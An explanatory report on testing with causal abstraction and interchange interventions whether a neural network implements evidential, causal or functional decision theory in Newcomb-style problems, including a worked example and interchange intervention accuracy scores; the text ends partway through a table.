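# Testing with causal abstraction whether a neural network implements a decision theory

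## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. One of its most disputed puzzles is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

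Philosophers use the problem to argue about which rule for making choices is right. For a neural network that makes choices, we can ask instead which rule it computes, if any. One way to test this is with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what happens inside a complicated system.

The rest of this report uses three rules, under each of which an agent should maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rules differ in which probabilities they use.

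The conditional rule, from evidential decision theory, uses the probability of each outcome given that one performs the act. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw this, so the million is 99% likely to be there. If utility equals dollars, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth $11,000, from a 1% chance of the million plus the sure thousand, so under this rule one should take only the opaque box.

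Causal decision theory uses the interventional rule, which evaluates each act by what would follow if the act were set from outside. The forecast has already been made, so the act cannot change it. The agent therefore assigns the same probability to the million being in the box under both acts. Whatever that probability is, taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, so the rule recommends taking both.

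The logical rule comes from functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to the other two in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The theory treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that other things in the world may also compute. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. An accurate predictor has in effect already run the agent's decision function. The agent should therefore choose the output that would be best if every instance of the function returned it, which is to take one box.

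Which recommendation is correct is still disputed. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer, and causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. We can test what a network computes without settling this dispute.

### Why the choice alone is not enough

Suppose a language model takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Two of the three rules recommend that, so the choice doesn't show which of them the model follows, or whether it follows any of the three. The model may have memorised a popular answer, since its training text contains a great deal of argument about the problem. Or it may rely on a heuristic, such as declining the smaller prize whenever the story contains a reliable predictor. An informal survey on the forum LessWrong, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found that all the major models one-boxed and offered similar explanations: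 the training data may have suggested the answer, or the answer may be easier to reach by reasoning in words.

Asking a model more questions helps show which decision theory it uses, but only up to a point. DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 537 multiple-choice questions on problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of them have objectively correct answers and the other 130 are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. But a model can do well on the 407 by knowing what each theory recommends, whichever theory (if any) governs its own choices. The attitude questions record only the model's answers, not how it reached them.

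Heuristics can be hard to detect from a model's answers because they agree with the proper calculation on most inputs. Language models usually compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m correctly, but Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that separate cues from the numbers and the units explain the models' answers better than conversion to a common scale does. Well-chosen questions can expose such a heuristic where its cues conflict. In general, though, finding out how a model reaches its answers requires examining its internals, because different internal processes can produce the same answers to every question.

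### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds a number, its activation, which is calculated from activations in earlier layers. Training sets the weights used in these calculations. In a language model, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and every layer holds a long list of activations for each token.

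Anyone who has a network's weights can recompute every number in its computation and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But a list of several thousand activations is not recognizable as a belief about a predictor. We want a short description of the network in terms of a few meaningful quantities, and some assurance that the description is true.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm proposed to describe it as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. In the network, the variables are neurons and the weights determine the mechanisms. The proposed algorithm is called the high-level model, and its variables are its inputs, intermediate results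 and output.

An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism by replacing its function with a constant, so the variable takes a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Variables that depend on it change accordingly, and variables that come before it stay the same.

### A swap in the hierarchical equality task

The standard illustration is the hierarchical equality task, which does not involve decisions. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and False if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results.

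Suppose the input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches, the second does not, and the algorithm returns False. If we intervene to hold the variable for the first pair at "different", the pentagons are still identical, but the last step now compares "different" with "different" and returns True.

In a network one rarely knows which activations would amount to "different", so one borrows them from another run. This is the interchange intervention, or swap. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, but replaces part of its internal state with the value which that part takes on a source input. Geiger and colleagues work through an example with the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square and the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle. In the high-level model, a swap of the first-pair variable goes like this:

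| Run | First pair | Second pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input alone | same | different | False |
| Source input alone | different | same | False |
| Base input with the first-pair value from the source | different | different | True |

The output after the swap is True, which neither input produces by itself. If the network also outputs True after the corresponding swap, the swap cannot have merely copied the source run's final answer, which was False.

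Doing the same in a network requires an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network's state. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand so that they would know the alignment. Four neurons in its first hidden layer encode how the first two objects differ, and four more do the same for the other two. Copying the first four activations from the source run into the base run changes the network's output to True, as the algorithm requires. With three shapes and four positions there are only 81 inputs, so every swap can be checked. Each variable has 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and changing both variables at once gives 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network's output matches the algorithm's in every case.

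One successful swap would have shown much less. The four neurons might instead store the identity of the first object, with later layers doing all the comparing. The swap in the table would then put a square in the first position of the base input, so the first pair would differ and the output would again be True. A source that begins with two squares separates the two hypotheses. Its first pair matches, so swapping in the result of the comparison leaves the base output at False, while swapping in the identity of the first object still changes it to True. The test therefore needs inputs for which the rival algorithms give different outputs after a swap, and the same will hold for rival decision rules.

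A trained network, unlike one built by hand, comes with no known alignment, and inspecting the weights does not reveal one. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the task until it made no errors, then used a learned search to find which directions in a layer's state to swap. They compared several high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly, so the network's answers alone could not distinguish between them. For the algorithm that checks both pairs, the network's output after a swap in the first layer matched the algorithm's in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the layer and of the swapped part. For the algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, the match stayed near 50% in every layer, which is about chance. These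 figures are the best of three searches and were scored on the same swaps the search learned from, so they somewhat overstate the fit, but the gap between the two algorithms is far too wide for this to explain.

Swaps also differ from two other common ways of studying activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact off a network's internal state. It can succeed even where the network makes no use of the fact: Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role at all. Steering does change the state, by pushing it in some direction, but it may push it to values that no input would produce. In a swap the new values are, as Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, stressed, ones that the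 representation takes on for some real input. (When the experimenter swaps only part of a state, the combination may still be new to the network.)

### Two meanings of "intervention"

The interventional rule and the interchange intervention have similar names and are easy to confuse. Both involve overriding a mechanism, but they differ in who overrides it and in which model.

An agent that uses the interventional rule overrides a mechanism in its model of the world. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the calculation for Newcomb's problem. The agent's disposition causes both its act and the forecast, so the act is normally evidence about the forecast. Setting the act from outside cuts the link between disposition and act, so the act is no longer evidence about what is in the box. This intervention is hypothetical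 and happens only in the agent's calculation.

The experimenter overrides a mechanism in the network itself, physically changing some activations in a running computation to values they would not otherwise have had.

Suppose a network chooses by the conditional rule, and part of its state holds the probability of finding the million given each act. The base input describes the usual predictor, who is right 99% of the time. The source input describes one who is right half the time, so the choice gives no evidence about whether the million is in the box. An experimenter copies that part of the state from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is correct, the network now takes both boxes, because the probabilities no longer favour one-boxing. The experimenter has intervened on the network, but the network has not computed what would happen if its act were set from outside. Experimenters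 can also intervene on the hierarchical equality network, which has no acts to consider. A network that uses the interventional rule, however, computes what would happen if its act were set from outside even when no one changes its activations. A successful swap is therefore not in itself evidence for the interventional rule over the conditional one, and testing with causal abstraction does not favour causal decision theory.

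Intervening on a different variable can reverse a verdict. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates the agent's subjective model from the real situation, and distinguishes setting the agent's act from setting the agent's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, setting the act does not change the forecast, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more. A policy-maker who sets the theory may also change the forecast, if the predictor can detect how the agent reasons. Sjölander assumes that agents' models are accurate and that the predictor is good enough for evidential agents to take one box. Causal agents then do better on average only if following their theory raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is one in a thousand with the usual prizes.

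### The order of work

In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues divide a causal abstraction analysis into three stages: stating a hypothesis as a causal model, searching for an alignment, and verifying it with swaps. Testing a decision rule takes some work before the first stage and more after the last. "Maximises expected utility" contains no variable that one could swap, so the experimenter first has to write each rule as an algorithm with explicit intermediate steps. The experimenter then has to define what counts as a match between algorithm and network, and find decision problems on which the rules lead to different choices. It makes sense to look for the rule's probabilities and utilities in the activations only after these steps. A flexible enough search may find a match in a network that has no such algorithm, so the experimenter needs to limit the search and try it on networks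 whose workings are already known. The swap may also produce the effect by itself, by pushing the network into a state it never normally enters, so this has to be checked separately. Even after these checks, the result is usually an imperfect score, and the experimenter has to settle what it means before judging the results from networks that make choices.

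## Writing the three decision rules as algorithms with internal variables

Decision theorists usually state a rule as a formula for expected utility. The formulas omit some of the intermediate variables that a swap requires, but they show where the three rules differ and therefore which variable an experimenter most needs to find.

### The three formulas

Let A stand for the agent's act, U for its utility and Obs for what it has observed before choosing. E[U | ...] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar, and do(...) marks an intervention, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. MacDermott and colleagues write the rules in this way:

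- Conditional rule: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a, Obs].
- Interventional rule: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a), Obs].
- Logical rule: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | do(policy = π)], calculated in a logical-causal graph.

A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every possible observation.

All three calculations can use the same kind of diagram, a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism. For the act, this node is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy corresponds to the agent's disposition and has arrows to the act and to the mechanism behind the prediction.

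Under the conditional rule, the act is evidence about the policy, and so about the forecast. The interventional rule removes that evidence by cutting the arrow from policy to act. Under the logical rule, the agent sets the policy itself, which affects both the act and the forecast, so whether the million is there depends on the agent's choice.

The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the words "logical-causal" matter. Two agents with identical source code must each cooperate or defect. Each does best by defecting against a cooperator, next best if both cooperate, worse if both defect, and worst by cooperating against a defector. Setting one agent's policy could mean changing how the code compiles only on that agent's machine, which leaves the twin unchanged, or changing how it compiles everywhere it runs, which changes the twin too. Pearl's causal graphs use the first, physical reading, but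 functional decision theory needs the second.

### Choosing acts or choosing policies

The third formula, unlike the others, also leaves out Obs. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box on seeing the million there. An agent that conditions on seeing the million learns nothing more from its own act, so evidential decision theory now agrees with causal decision theory that it should take both boxes. Functional decision theory evaluates the policy without conditioning on the observation, so it favors one-boxing on seeing the million, since that policy leads the predictor to put the million there. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that two-boxers win about $11,000 on average, while agents who have bound themselves to take one box whenever it is full win $990,010.

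MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateful if it selects an act and conditions on observations, and updateless if it selects a policy and does not. Either version can be evidential, causal or functional, which gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential (updateful) | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal (updateful) | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
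| Updateful functional | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional (updateless) | one box | one box | cooperate |

Five of the six theories recommend taking one box in the original problem, so observing a network take one box rules out only one theory. In all three problems, updateless evidential theory recommends the same choices as functional theory, and ordinary evidential theory recommends the same choices as updateful functional theory, so a network's choices in these problems can't distinguish the theories within either pair.

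According to MacDermott and colleagues, updateless evidential theory and functional theory seem to disagree only on problems that some philosophers doubt are well-defined. Their example is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking is harmless. An evidential agent may refrain from smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not depend on the output of its decision function.

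A test can compare only the rules that someone has written down, and these six are not the only possibilities. For example, Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory", under which agents should maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

### From a formula to an algorithm

E[U | A = a] is a single number, and a network could arrive at it in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to an algorithm by treating each theory as a step-by-step procedure. The agent starts with a model of the world. For each act, it derives a "hypothetical", a description of how things would be if it took that act. It then evaluates the hypotheticals and takes the act whose hypothetical has the highest value. The theories differ only in what the model contains and how the agent derives the hypotheticals from it. In evidential theory, the model is a probability distribution, which the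 agent conditions on the act. Causal theory adds a graph of causes, and functional theory adds a graph that also shows what depends on the output of the decision function.

A high-level model of any of the rules therefore needs at least these variables:

- credences: how likely each relevant state of the world is, such as the box being full
- dependence: how the probability of each state or outcome varies with the act
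- utilities: how good each outcome is
- expected utilities: one number for each act
- comparison: which of those numbers is the largest, and hence which act to take

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show where the conditional and interventional rules separate. Let s be a hidden state, such as the contents of the opaque box, and e the outcome that the agent receives. The two rules assign these probabilities to the outcome:

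- Conditional: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a), summing over the hidden states s.
- Interventional: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s), summing over the same states.

The first formula differs from the second only in using P(s | a) instead of P(s). Two networks could store identical utilities and compare expected utilities in the same way while following different rules. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find the part of the network's internal state that encodes any dependence of s on a.

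The formula leaves open how a network obtains P(s | a). The network might take the number directly from a sentence such as "the predictor is right 90% of the time". Or it might calculate it by Bayes' rule from the probability that the box is full and the probability that the agent one-boxes in each case. Everitt and colleagues set up Newcomb's problem in the second way: the box is full half the time, and the agent one-boxes with probability 1 − ε if it is full and ε if it is empty. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 1 − ε that the box is full given one-boxing. Both methods lead to the same choice, but only the second contains a belief about the agent's own behaviour that an experimenter could swap.

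An agent's belief about its own acts can cause trouble for the conditional rule. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent certain of one-boxing cannot condition on two-boxing, which has probability zero. In their version the agent ignores such acts, so it one-boxes whatever the boxes contain. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a less certain agent, which would take the best act only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. Conditional on taking that act, its hardware is probably damaged, so the rule may rank a worse act higher. A high-level model of the conditional rule must therefore include either a belief about the agent's own acts or a stipulation that makes this belief unnecessary.

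The conditional rule has more than one version when an agent chooses more than once. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an action-evidential version, which treats only the next act as evidence, from a policy-evidential version, which also treats the agent's planned future acts as evidence. In their example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and later it may meet a kitten that it would enjoy petting. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, since petting is a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent counts this future refusal as evidence that it is healthy and skips the doctor, while the action-evidential agent doesn't count it in advance and pays the doctor. An experimenter who tested only one version could therefore wrongly conclude that a network does not use the conditional rule.

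The interventional rule has only one natural extension to sequences of choices, because an act set from outside is no evidence about anything that came before it. But a high-level model of this rule must specify what was already settled before the act, which the evidential versions can ignore. Everitt and colleagues show that one can move uncertainty out of the hidden state and into later chance events without changing any probability that an evidential agent uses. This move may change a causal agent's choices, because the interventional rule treats what was settled before the act differently from what happens afterwards.

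### A running example

A constructed problem with a single choice avoids most of these complications. A chooser faces a small box that holds 1 unit of utility and a large box that holds either M units or nothing, where M is 1 or 10. It can take only the large box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). With probability q, which is 0.5 or 0.9, the contents of the large box match the act: full if the chooser one-boxes, empty if it two-boxes. The problem states M, q and which of three links connects the act to the contents:

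- Causal link: a machine fills the large box or leaves it empty after the choice, responding correctly to the act with probability q.
- Same-function link: before the choice, a predictor runs its own copy of the chooser's decision function. It fills the box if the copy one-boxes and leaves it empty otherwise, but makes random errors, so the contents match the act with probability q.
- Common-cause link: a trait that the chooser cannot observe influences both its act and whether the box is full. Neither the act nor the decision function affects the contents.

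Let p₁ be the probability that the chooser's rule assigns to a full box if the chooser one-boxes, and p₂ the probability if the chooser two-boxes. One-boxing is worth M × p₁ and two-boxing is worth M × p₂ + 1, so one-boxing is better when M × (p₁ − p₂) is greater than 1. Let D = p₁ − p₂. Every rule is then "one-box if M × D exceeds 1", and the rules differ only in the value they give to D.

Under the conditional rule, p₁ is q and p₂ is 1 − q, so D is 2q − 1 for every link. Under the interventional rule, D is 2q − 1 only for the causal link, where the act causes the box to be filled. For the other links, setting the act does not change the probability of a full box, so D is 0. Under the logical rule, D is 2q − 1 for the causal link. It is also 2q − 1 for the same-function link, because a different output from the function would change the output of the predictor's copy. D is 0 for the common-cause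 link, because the trait does not depend on the function's output.

| Link | D, conditional rule | D, interventional rule | D, logical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2q − 1 | 2q − 1 | 2q − 1 |
| Same function | 2q − 1 | 0 | 2q − 1 |
| Common cause | 2q − 1 | 0 | 0 |

If q is 0.9, then 2q − 1 is 0.8. With M = 10, M(2q − 1) is 8, so the chooser should one-box wherever the table has 2q − 1. With M = 1, it is only 0.8, so the chooser should take both boxes. If q is 0.5, then D is 0 everywhere and taking both boxes is always better. The three links, two prizes and two match probabilities make twelve problems, and the rules disagree about the act only in the two with M = 10, q = 0.9 and a link other than the causal one.

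The same rule can be implemented by several algorithms. Suppose a chooser follows the interventional rule with a common-cause link and M = 10. It could calculate both expected utilities, which requires a credence p that the box is full, and compare 10p with 10p + 1. Or it could set D to 0 and compare M × D with 1, which doesn't require p. Both algorithms always make the same choice. Finding no sign of p in a network is therefore evidence against the first algorithm but not against the interventional rule.

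The table also relies on stipulations that the wording of the problem has to convey. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, two of which apply here. The match probability must be the same for both acts, and nothing else the chooser knows may change it. The second condition can easily fail when there is a common cause. If the trait works by giving the chooser an inclination that the chooser can notice, the inclination already reveals the trait and the act adds no further evidence, so D would be 0 under the conditional rule too. Philosophers have used this point, known as the tickle defence, to argue that evidential theory permits smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

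Neal also raises a difficulty for the same-function link. Statistical patterns could give a predictor moderate accuracy, but Neal argues that predicting people almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts. A simulated participant could not tell that it was simulated, so any participant might be the simulation, and its choice might cause the box to be filled. Causal decision theory then favours one-boxing. In the running example, suppose the chooser thinks it equally likely that it is the copy or the original and cares only about what the original receives. If it is the copy, one-boxing raises the chance of the large prize by 2q − 1. If it is the original, one-boxing lowers its payoff by 1. The interventional rule therefore recommends one-boxing when M × (2q − 1) exceeds 1, as the conditional rule does. For the two rules to differ, the chooser must be told that it is the original.

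### Why the logical rule is the hardest to write down

Applying the logical rule means working out what would follow if a function returned a different output from the one it does. A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like working out what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part could not possibly be true a counterpossible, and they have no agreed theory of how to evaluate one.

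Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator called "true", which would adjust an agent's beliefs to a scenario in which some mathematical sentence holds. They concede that it is unclear how to define this operator, so they instead give the agent a graph that already shows how changing the function's output would change everything else, and apply Pearl's do operator to that graph. They write that learning such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

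MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent could learn the probabilities for the conditional rule by watching similar agents choose. For the interventional rule, it could learn them by assigning acts to such agents at random, provided that the predictor could not foresee the assignments. But no one has described an experiment that would show what follows from a logical intervention.

#### Attempts at a formal definition

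Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways of formalising updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory. In the first, the agent's algorithm is a node in a graph. The agent tries out each policy at that node, propagates the change and picks the policy with the best result. Building the graph requires recognising every copy of the algorithm in the world, including copies in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. The graph must also include anything that depends on the algorithm without being an exact copy, such as an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise or, less directly, anyone who acts on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein can draw the right graph for the 80% opponent by hand but have no general method for producing it.

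Their second approach doesn't use the graph. The environment is a program that computes an outcome, so the agent can search for proofs of statements of the form "if my algorithm returns policy P, the outcome is O". The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. The copies don't have to be identified in advance, since any proof about the outcome must take them into account.

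This procedure works in some problems, but it can fail when an "if" clause is false. Suppose an algorithm always returns Low, and that High, Medium and Low would lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. We can prove that the algorithm does not return Medium. In standard logic a false statement implies everything, so we can also prove that if the algorithm returns Medium, the payoff is 3. The procedure may then select Medium as the best policy. It avoids this error when it evaluates its own choice, because it adopts any policy that it can prove it will not adopt, so such a proof would lead to a contradiction. But it still gives wrong answers about other algorithms, and it needs a proof for each policy, which makes it poorly suited to problems that involve chance.

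The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define a logical version of the do-operator. An ordinary intervention affects only the future, but a logical intervention may have effects that the agent has already observed, such as a full transparent box. The post therefore proposes that the agent forget what it has observed downstream of its decision, cut the links from upstream, and then condition on the decision. Keeping the upstream links would give a variant closer to evidential decision theory, and the post does not settle which is better. One starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and revises it until its probabilistic dependencies fit the agent's beliefs about the logical facts. The post acknowledges that a complete formalisation could not rely on this guess.

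#### Whether the problem is avoidable

Some philosophers doubt that the rule needs impossible suppositions. Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could have been true. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision algorithm" can refer to the particular function the agent actually runs, or to whichever function it might have run. Only the first reading leads to impossible suppositions. The second is enough for the theory's usual recommendations, and it suits agents who, like most people, do not know exactly which function they run. Kocurek accepts that the difficulty may remain for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

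Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a variant in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. The predictor studied the function the agent actually runs, so imagining a different one helps only if the agent also imagines the predictor's forecast changing to match. They think this brings back the impossible supposition. Kocurek instead holds fixed that the predictor reliably tracks the agent's function, so the forecast would change if the function did.

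Another objection, cited in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), is that no probability function could do what the theory needs, since probability functions require certainty about logical facts and everything they entail. Kocurek replies that this confuses the theorist's language with the agent's. The theorist's description of the agent's beliefs can obey the laws of probability even if the agent, in its own terms, is supposing a contradiction. On this account, the agent evaluates a counterpossible by considering other interpretations of its terms that make the supposition true, and checking what else would then be true. Which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and Kocurek does not claim to have a complete theory of how.

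#### What a stated dependence makes testable

The running example avoids the unsolved part by stating the link. The high-level model takes "the predictor runs the same function" as an input, much as Yudkowsky and Soares give their agent a graph. This makes the logical rule as definite as the other two, with D equal to 2q − 1 for the causal and same-function links and 0 for the common cause. The graph-based version and both of Kocurek's readings give these values, so an experimenter can test for them without deciding between the accounts.

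Passing would show that a network uses a stated dependence as the logical rule requires. It would not show that the network can detect a dependence that isn't stated, for instance when a predictor runs differently written code or only approximates the network's reasoning. There is not yet an agreed algorithm for that harder task against which to compare the network.

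## What counts as a match between a network and a decision rule

Each rule is now an algorithm with variables that an experimenter can change. The network has far more variables, and none is labelled D. We therefore need to define when two causal models with different variables match. Geiger and colleagues give a very loose definition, a strict one, and a compromise that suits trained networks.

### Three definitions

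Call the network L (low-level) and the algorithm H (high-level). Run(L, i) is the full list of values that the network's variables take under an intervention i, and Run(H, j) is the same for the algorithm under an intervention j. Two maps connect the models. The map τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

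τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The equation requires both procedures to give the same values. Supplying an input also counts as an intervention here, so the equation covers ordinary behaviour as well as swaps.

This is loose because τ may compute a high-level variable from any mixture of neurons. Constructive abstraction is stricter. Each high-level variable X gets its own set of neurons, no neuron belongs to two sets, and the remaining neurons are ignored. A map π(X) converts the activations of X's neurons into a value of X. Together these maps make up a τ, which we can call τ(π), and they also fix which interventions correspond, ω(π). H is a constructive abstraction of L if

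τ(π)(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(π)(i)).

The equation is the same as before, but the translation must now work variable by variable. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such translation amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging the values of each group. For a network that solves the running example, one might drop the neurons that track punctuation, merge forty others into the variable D, and treat every activation pattern that occurs when D is 0.8 as one value.

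The experimenter can derive the maps for intermediate variables instead of writing them by hand, by running the network and the algorithm on the same input and mapping the state of the chosen neurons to the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. This fails if the neurons enter the same state on two inputs for which the variable's values differ, and then H does not abstract L under that alignment. The method also leaves the maps undefined for states that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that a network that passes every swap satisfies constructive abstraction restricted to the states that inputs produce.

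Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two middle neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) gives them activations of about 0.94 and −0.34, and the input (0, 1) gives about 0.34 and 0.94. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the second run into the first gives 0.34 and −0.34, a pair that no input produces. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs as separate coordinates, so one can swap either without changing the other.

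The third definition allows such a change of coordinates before the grouping. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that re-describes the network's state. If F is the network's own calculation, the re-described network calculates

F*(v) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(v))).

That is, it converts the new coordinates back into activations, does what the network always did, and converts the result into the new coordinates. Because φ is invertible, no information is lost. Write φ(L) for the re-described network. H is an abstraction of L under translation if, for some φ in an allowed class C,

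τ(π)(Run(φ(L), i)) = Run(H, ω(π)(i)).

The class C might contain only rotations, or all linear maps, or all invertible functions. A larger class can only make a match easier to find.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

These definitions are all-or-nothing, and a trained network seldom satisfies any of them perfectly. To grade a match, one has to choose how to compare the two end states, which interventions to try and how often, and how to summarise the results. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, compares only the outputs, tries swaps, and takes the average:

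IIA = average over swaps i of [1 if the network's output after i equals the algorithm's output after ω(i), otherwise 0].

If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. When the inputs differ, IIA also measures how well the algorithm predicts the effect of changing a variable inside the network. The score depends on which swaps the experimenter samples. Some researchers have proposed using the largest discrepancy instead of an average, so that a few failures would still affect the result when most swaps are easy.

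### What a decision rule demands of the network

To match a decision rule under these definitions, a network must hold its credences, the dependence of the contents on the act, and the utilities in parts of its state that the experimenter can change separately. In the running example, the experimenter must be able to swap D without changing M, and M without changing D. A network might instead form a single overall estimate of how good a bet the large box is. It could still choose correctly on all twelve problems, but once it had formed that estimate, swapping it could not give the network the source's D together with the base's M.

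The swapped value also has to combine correctly with the values that stay in place. After a swap of D, the network should one-box exactly when M from the base times D from the source exceeds 1, and after a swap of M, exactly when M from the source times D from the base exceeds 1. The experimenter can also take D from one source and M from another, which gives 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations. In that case, the predicted act does not depend on the base.

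These swaps test how the network uses D after computing it. But the three rules differ only in the value they give D, so the test also needs sources for which those values differ. Suppose the source has a common-cause link with q = 0.9, and the base has M = 10. Under the conditional rule, the source supplies D = 0.8, and the network should one-box after the swap. Under the other two rules, the source supplies D = 0, and the network should take both boxes. A source with the same-function link separates the interventional rule from the other two.

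Finally, the comparison of expected utilities has to produce the act. One version of the conditional rule calculates a separate expected utility for each act. With M = 10 and q = 0.5, one-boxing is worth 5 and two-boxing 6. With M = 1 and q = 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.1. The chooser therefore takes both boxes in each problem. If the experimenter copies only the value of two-boxing from the second problem into the first, the chooser compares 5 with 1.1 and should take one box. A network would still take both boxes if it calculated these utilities but chose its act in some other way, or if it followed the conditional rule by comparing M × D with 1, without calculating the two utilities.

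### A worked failure

Suppose a network follows the conditional rule and chooses correctly in all twelve problems. An experimenter suspects that a certain part of its state holds D. In fact that part holds the finished decision. Here is one swap in full, with a causal link in the base and a same-function link in the source:

| Run | M | D | M × D | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone (q = 0.5) | 10 | 0 | 0 | two boxes |
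| Source alone (q = 0.9) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | two boxes |
| Algorithm: base with the source's D | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | one box |
| Network: base with the source's decision | 10 | not swapped | not used | two boxes |

The source's D, combined with the base's larger prize, should have changed the choice. Instead, the network received the source's decision, which the source's smaller prize had already determined.

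IIA is the share of the 144 ordered pairs of a base and a source on which the network and the algorithm agree. After the swap, the network repeats the source's act, so it one-boxes when the source has M = 10 and q = 0.9. The algorithm one-boxes when the *base* has M = 10 and the source has q = 0.9. They disagree whenever the source has q = 0.9 and the base has a different prize from the source. Six sources have q = 0.9, and each has six bases with the other prize, which makes 36 mismatches. IIA is therefore 108/144, or 75%.

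A part of the state that the network does not use at all gets the same score. Swapping it leaves the base's act unchanged, which is wrong whenever the base has M = 10 and the two match probabilities differ, again in 36 pairs. Even when the swapped part really does hold D, a wrong hypothesis about the rule can score higher than 75%. In every row of the following table the network follows the conditional rule:

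| What the swapped part holds | Rule tested | Mismatches in 144 | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | conditional | 0 | 100% |
| D | logical | 12 | 92% |
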